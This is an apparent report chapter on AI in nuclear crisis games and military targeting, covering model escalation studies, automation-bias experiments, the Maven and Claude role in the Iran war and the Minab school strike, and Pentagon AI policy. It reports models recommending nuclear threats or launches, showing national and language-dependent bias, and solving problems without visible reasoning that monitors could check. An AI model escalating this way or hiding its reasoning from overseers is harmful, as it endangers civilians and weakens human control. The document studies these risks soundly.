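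Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that decision-support systems that recommend nuclear threats this readily could help to normalise them.

The answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The five answers to a question on escalation all matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A head of government who asked such a system the same question twice might be told to threaten nuclear force the first time and not the second.

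The models' recommendations also varied by country. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended nuclear threats or use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike had less effect. It raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

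Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, found a stronger effect of nationality in newer models. In one scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its civilians only by destroying a missile battery, and the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This was a blogger's informal experiment with small samples, but if larger tests confirm such a bias, a government could buy an AI adviser that systematically favours its rival.

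Touchent (2026) found much higher rates of nuclear use in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, varied only who was winning and the language of the prompt, and ran each version 30 times. In English, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs whether their side was losing, level or far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing and in none when it was level or far ahead.

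Language changed some of these results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs when its side was winning, but in none of the Japanese runs. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Two ministries could buy the same model and get different advice because their staff speak different languages. Translation is not a general safeguard, though, because the models that nearly always launched in English did so in every language.

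### Whether the rules reward escalation

Jensen and colleagues, Payne and Touchent all tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with five options and no score to win | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the tactical-use level in 17% of games |
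| Payne, with a deadline | A similar crisis with a final turn | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent, in English | A last move against an unarmed country | Launched in every run |

How often a model uses nuclear weapons therefore depends on the game as well as the model. Touchent designed a game in which launching was the winning move, to test whether anything would hold a model back. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. A launch in that game is poor evidence of what the model would advise in a conflict with a country that could fire back.

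Payne's rules also favoured escalation, though less openly. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. If one side chose a tactical strike at 450 and the other a nuclear posture at 175, the gap was 275 points. A concession would have widened the gap and lost more territory. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but the game counted as mutual destruction only if both chose full nuclear war on the same turn. Under these rules, the models' refusal to concede anything is much less surprising. But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played under them too and held back in the open-ended games even though it kept losing.

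League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* by leaving out the goal. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let AI players describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

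The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the missing goal or the free-form moves made their early games calmer than Payne's. Within their own series, though, the players moved freely in every game, so the new goal is the likelier reason for the change. Real governments have goals in a crisis, but few have a single goal that outweighs the survival of their cities.

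Lists of options may distort the results less than goals do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out that real strategic exercises also have fixed roles and limited choices, and that planners usually give leaders a few courses of action to compare. To check the effect of the lists, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, but most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Without that option, a model that would have proposed a conditional deal could have appeared to reject any deal.

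Other simulations produced more restraint. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Nuclear use occurred mostly when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign, and it usually stayed limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. His instructions may have produced some of the caution, as Payne's scoring may have produced some of the aggression.

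### Models that repeat what they have read

A model might also escalate because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that models learn about nuclear crises from texts that dwell on threats and resolve. States publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private meetings whose contents never reach the training data. People have also written much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

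League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way can't be responding to the current situation. It would be least useful in a new kind of crisis, when a government would most want advice.

A model's answer can also depend on whether it treats the crisis as fiction. When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, several models refused to reply, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine models then played. A model that launches in a game might refuse in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring, because an official who wanted an answer could present the real crisis as a game too.

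League and Dawson point out that researchers can measure a model's habits precisely by running a game a thousand times, but cannot tell from those runs whether the habits are mistaken. For that, they need something outside the model to compare it with. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), for example, compared a committee of people with a GPT-4 committee. Both received the same briefing and managed the same crisis over a disabled American destroyer, against human players acting for China. Jensen and colleagues have no human baseline, so their results show which models threaten nuclear force more often than others, but not whether any of them does so more often than a human adviser would.

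A language model can also distort a game when it acts as referee. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, call one form of this "escalation-through-adjudication". Suppose a player orders ships to "shadow" an enemy convoy, and the model running the game reports that the ships have blocked it. The next player then responds to a blockade that nobody ordered. Matlin and Riedl conclude that no game run with language models should inform doctrine or crisis decisions without a documented case that the game is safe to rely on. Payne's games avoided this problem because fixed rules determined the results of the chosen actions.

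### From escalation to delegation

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a sound objection to using the games as forecasts. It matters less for a government that plans to use a model as an adviser, because it needs to know how the model behaves. The games suggest that such a government should test the exact model, prompt and language it intends to use, with and without time pressure, and ask every question several times.

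No government is known to have given a language model the powers that models have in these games. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model could still influence the decision by ranking the options. How much it would do so depends on how readily officials defer to machine advice, which a game without officials cannot measure.

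Results like these could discourage delegation. Horowitz expects armed forces to avoid systems they can't control, and a model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and talks the next should worry any commander. But governments may also judge such systems by whether they win. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude won every match against another model by escalating further than its rivals, while GPT-5.2, the most restrained, lost all of its matches. A ministry that chose its adviser from those results would pick the model that escalates, even if its success came from a scoring rule that wouldn't apply in a real war.

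## Experiments on how well people check machine advice

Most governments that use AI in serious decisions promise that a person will stay involved. That promise matters only if the person catches a good share of the software's mistakes without rejecting its sound advice. Automation bias leads people to miss mistakes. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, can do as much harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

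### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds, in which part or all of a feature they needed was hidden.

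After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

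Participants' response to AI advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
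| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to check it.

The figures only partly support this explanation. They include switches to the right answer, so a high switching rate is not necessarily bad. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so the typical participant had good reason to take advice.

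### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, civilians switched to it 18 per cent of the time and cadets 8 per cent.

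Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

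Both groups seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials. The published total is 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

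### Soldiers and officials who did not simply defer

The study *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), offers better evidence of aversion. In two experiments, it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants were strongly averse to the software's advice, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. When the software explained its recommendations, the aversion weakened and people evaluated the advice more thoughtfully.

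This eases concern about blind obedience, but a reviewer who often rejects recommendations is not necessarily a good one. A useful reviewer has to reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would reject about half of all recommendations, but would stop justified strikes as often as bad ones.

In experiments on public administration, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, and work with public officials did not find simple automatic deference either.

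A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, with no significant difference between the two. If reviewers in a benefits office did the same, they might overrule the software often enough to look independent while still accepting the mistakes that matched their prejudices. An audit that counted only how often they overruled the software would not detect this bias.

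### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior commanders. He varied the features of AI systems and measured how each one affected the officers' trust in using AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that they trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it, and when it was subject to international oversight. He concludes that this contradicts earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

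In an earlier article, *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko wrote that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a comparable power. But he warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve systems they do not trust, so these doubts might not keep the systems out of use.

A survey can show which systems officers want, but not whether they would notice a wrong target when tired. If human control makes officers more willing to use AI, a promise of human review could speed up delegation even when the review is poor.

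### Too many cases for one reviewer

Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case catches half of the errors. Checking every case would stop 50 errors but take about 167 hours. In an eight-hour day the reviewer can check 48 cases and has to wave through the other 952. If the errors are spread evenly, the share that the reviewer stops is

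share of cases checked × share of errors caught = 0.048 × 0.5 = 0.024

or 2.4 errors a day. Nearly 98 of the 100 errors go through, each with a person's approval on it. A perfect reviewer working at the same speed would stop only five. And if the reviewer also overturned one in twenty of the correct recommendations among the 48, that would add about two new errors and cancel nearly all the benefit.

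The reviewer could instead spend 29 seconds on every case, which would be better if more than 2.4 per cent of the errors were obvious enough to spot in that time. Or the office could send the reviewer the 48 riskiest cases. If errors were four times as common among them, the reviewer would stop about ten errors a day. But somebody has to identify those cases, and if the software does it, the reviewer will never see the errors in cases the software rates as safe.

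The example optimistically assumes that people check equally well however busy they are. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes, citing earlier research, that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too heavily on software. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice. Participants also saw less of the aircraft in those rounds, so the extra switching may have come from missing information as much as from haste.

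### Something to check against

Reviewers need their own reasons to doubt a recommendation. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Skill helps only if the reviewer has information the software did not supply, as the American officers did in 1980 when they compared a faulty computer's missile counts with the sensors. Suppose 60 of the office's 100 daily errors come from bad data, and the reviewer sees only the same data. The reviewer could catch at most the other 40, even with unlimited time.

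Without such information, people rely on how trustworthy the software seems. Describing the AI as extensively tested made Horowitz and Kahn's participants nearly two percentage points more likely to switch, and the description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. Cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

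Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system should get more trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were relying on a claim they could not check, and a supplier's exaggerated claims might influence them in the same way.

Good software can weaken review too. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose better software cuts the office's daily errors from 100 to 10, and a reviewer with time for every case grows complacent and catches a tenth of them instead of half. Uncaught errors would fall from 50 to 9 a day, leaving the public much better off. But the reviewer would stop only one error a day instead of 50, and would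 be out of practice if the software began to fail.

Training and office procedures can counteract some of this. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective measures against automation bias make people question the advice and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so the Israeli result does not mean that any explanation will work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that people rely less blindly on software when they have to answer to others for their decisions. A ministry could therefore require reviewers to record what they checked, but it would have to give them time to do so.

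### Answers without visible working

An explanation is easiest to check when the software has written out its steps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps. Its paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models the Institute had tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

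A person judging a recommendation may therefore receive an answer to a hard question without the steps behind it. They can ask for a justification and check whether its facts and logic are sound, but the justification may not show how the model reached the answer or where it went wrong. The most reliable check is then to solve the problem again. At 40 minutes a case, the reviewer in the example could check 12 cases a day instead of 48.

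### From the experiment to the command post

Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, an advantage that many real reviewers lack. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets sees the software's choice first and may never form an independent view. The experiments did not test what happens when the advice comes first. An office could easily adopt the order used in the experiments by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

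The experiments also differed from real work in ways that make their error rates hard to apply to it. About half of the advice was wrong, a far higher rate than a ministry would knowingly accept. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too little time to produce the complacency that might develop over months without a mistake. Participants also could not question the scripted advice, whereas a language model can answer objections. Its answers might help a reviewer find an error or persuade them to drop a correct doubt.

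Kahn and colleagues tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they fail to act when the software raises no alert. In a warning centre where software selects which signals officers see, failing to act may be the more dangerous error, because nobody is asked to approve anything.

Participants also worked alone, with no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would look like automation bias but would come from the senior officers who wrote the rules. Horowitz and Kahn describe a similar problem in the two Patriot accidents of 2003, which killed three people. The missile system's automated identification failed, and the established practice was to default to the automatic settings. Pressure for speed can have a similar effect, as in the 2026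 war against Iran, when software reportedly gave American commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days to obtain.

A ministry could learn more about its own reviewers by slipping recommendations it knows are wrong into their daily work and counting how many they stop. An army would have to run such a test more carefully, since the false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack appeared on live warning screens.

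## AI in military command and targeting, 2023 to 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that was ten times what the military could have managed before Maven. The campaign offers unusually detailed evidence of what an army hands to software in a real war, although much of it comes from anonymous officials.

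### What Maven and Claude did

Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications and shows it on one map. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An operator can select one, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can then process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

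Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of Maven in late 2024, but press reports describe its role in Iran only roughly. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike. That summary covers the whole system, which contains many models, so Claude may have ranked or summarised some targets that another model or a person had found.

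The figure of 1,000 refers to targets that American forces struck, and nobody has published how many of them the software proposed first. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. That is probably too strong for fixed sites such as bases. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that these are already on the military's lists, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

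Sources also differ on the campaign's total, and some count targets while others count strikes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence sites. Kane and Chaudhry give 13,000 as the number of strikes, but one target may take several missiles. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target or only that it displayed an aircraft's remaining fuel.

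### Who approved the targets

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The military has not disclosed how many officers approved targets, how long they spent on each, or how often they rejected one.

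One reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day, and about 17 seconds at 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, give 5,000 targets a day as the pace the programme has since made possible. American forces are not known to have struck that many targets on any day in Iran.

More reviewers change the picture a great deal. If each works a twelve-hour shift, then

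minutes per target = reviewers × 12 × 60 ÷ targets per day

The table applies this to three rates. The lowest, 342 a day, is the average over the 38 days. It falls within the range of 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reports for the campaign after its third week.

| Reviewers | 342 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, without a break | 4 minutes | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
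| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |

If an analyst and a lawyer must both look at every target, the times for each of them halve.

Two of these staffing levels come from real targeting cells. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 also had to find targets and match weapons to them, so they would have had less than 14 minutes to check each of 1,000 targets. The staffing of the cells that worked on Iran is not public.

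The calculation also assumes that officers reviewed each day's targets on that day. They could have checked fixed sites weeks before the war, and ten days of preparation would give them ten times as long. But officials who spoke to Bloomberg described something closer to the hurried case. They said the order for a large assault left staff much less time than in past wars, and that tasks that used to take hours took minutes with Maven (Erfan 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

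The top row of the table is nearly accurate for checks on civilian harm. According to the same officials, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing such harm from ten people to one. In a twelve-hour day, that person could have spent about 43 seconds on each of 1,000 targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has named at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. The school had its own website, and satellite images cited by Air Force Times show that a wall went up between it and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

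Early reports mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, described a probable intelligence error on a target list. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's sources agreed. Their reasoning, though limited, was sound, because the compound had been in American databases for years and no AI was needed to find it.

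Later reports explained why nobody had corrected the data. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but the finding never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's report on the investigation into missed notes and unconnected systems. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, says intelligence officers are expected to check old target data against newer satellite imagery before a strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to make this check.

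In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as one of several preventable failures. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. After the strike, though, the company added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target.

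It is still unclear whether software selected the school. Klare calls AI's part in the strike uncertain, but also reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that an AI-generated target list included the school without adequate human supervision. This is compatible with the account in The New York Times, since officers could have created coordinates for a site that software had listed. There is strong evidence that officers relied on data that was years out of date. The evidence that they also relied too much on software is weaker, because it comes mostly from unnamed officials describing an unreleased document. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released it. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly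 hit by US was on active missile site* (2026).

Outdated data can lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI need not have produced the faulty intelligence to matter, because it carried that intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. If the officials Bloomberg cited are right, staff also thought the software was checking how old the data were, while the supplier thought staff were doing it. In that case, people had stopped checking without anyone deciding to delegate the task.

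### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Officers can keep their authority when AI gives them in ten seconds an analysis that used to take ten hours. They can still refuse the recommendation, and could spend some of the time saved checking it. They lose that authority in practice if they no longer have an informed basis for refusing, or if refusing slows the operation so much that nobody does it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control.

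The number of people who approve a target can also be a poor guide to how well it was checked. Suppose five officers check a target in turn, each using separate sources, and each catches half of the mistakes that reach them. Only about 3 per cent of mistakes would get past all five. But if they all rely on the same record, they may all miss a mistake in it. Before Maven, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, which was slow but gave several people a chance to notice when two sources disagreed, much as separate sensor feeds exposed the faulty computer in 1980.

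As officials describe it, Maven fits the degree of delegation, among those set out at the start, in which software ranks recommendations and a person must approve them. Outsiders can't tell whether that approval is a real check without knowing how often reviewers reject targets and whether the rejected targets are the bad ones. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. If an army doesn't investigate its strikes, it can't know whether its software has made them more accurate.

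Some officers want to go further. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes that the American military organise AI agents into units under human commanders, who would give them a general intent and accept the risk. The agents would keep working when they could not reach the commander. They would have authority over individual actions, but the commander would remain responsible. This is one writer's proposal, based partly on agents he runs at home as a hobby, and the Pentagon has not adopted it.

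### The military case for the software

Commanders had good reason to want AI's help with reviewing surveillance imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. An army that relies only on human analysts therefore leaves most of its evidence unexamined, including evidence that a building is a school.

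Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On that estimate, an analyst with an hour for a target spent less than two minutes on analysis. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could spend the whole hour analysing that target, or two minutes on each of thirty targets. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Whether it does depends on whether the commander uses the time saved to study each target longer or to get through more targets.

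Maven can also strengthen a commander's control. A general who sees friendly units, enemy positions and civilian areas on one map knows more than one who waits for printouts from separate terminals, and can stop a strike sooner. In Minab, software that compared the old database entry with later satellite images might have saved the school, and Palantir's new function is meant to do something similar. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

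The results in Iran are a reason to be cautious about the value of speed. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still fighting in November. A commander can use a targeting system to count the sites left to hit, but not to determine whether hitting them will end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

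### Speed and assurance in American policy

Project Maven began in 2017 largely because analysts had too much video to watch, a problem they would have had even without a rival. In more recent documents, officials emphasise competition more. In his AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treats military AI as a race and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is close to the reasoning of the two-state game.

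The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. It also required the military to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, though Kane and Chaudhry note that it left the method to later guidance. In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a programme of record to preserve the military's "data-driven decision advantage" and make AI-supported decisions the cornerstone of its command system. The change gives Maven a lasting place in the budget and makes it harder to abandon, since units will plan and train around it. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network.

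President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and names assurance as one of four pillars. The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to comply with the law. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum repeats the demand to deploy new models within about a month, but makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The memorandum also sets no deadline for assurance.

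Thirty days is a short time to test a system that will help choose targets. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers would need to see it handle about 3,000 realistic cases in a row without a serious mistake. An expert would have to judge 100 cases a day for the whole month. A model that only just met this standard could still produce one wrong target a day at the pace of the war's opening. Testers would have to repeat the work for the next model.

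Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but argue that hurried evaluation defeats its purpose. Operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. They also think that competition depends more on how widely an army can use a technology than on who fields it first. If they are right, skipping tests to get ahead might cause an army to lose. The Pentagon is already showing signs of strain, having missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects.

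Rivalry seems to explain the haste of American policy better than it explains the decision to use AI. Iran had no comparable system, so American commanders did not need Maven to keep up with Iranian software. But the same software would matter in a war with China. Al-Monitor quoted a speaker at a Palantir event who described a "have, have-not world" in which the West must have what others lack. Officials also know that appealing to competition helps to win a budget, so their stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives.

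### Who sets the limits on Claude

Until 2026, Claude was the only advanced language model on the Pentagon's most secret networks. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those limits and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliges other Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military work, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed early results.

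The dispute, usually described as one over what AI should be allowed to do, was also over who controls a function once a government has delegated it. The Pentagon could argue that elected leaders and the law should set the limits of military action, and that a supplier with a veto takes some of that power from them. It had some reason to worry about depending on suppliers. Pirate Wires reports that an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and heightened the administration's fears about who controls the technology.

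Anthropic could answer that companies are free to refuse work, and that "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. Its contract briefly set a limit on delegation that neither Congress nor a treaty had imposed. This limit was fragile because the customer could look for another supplier.

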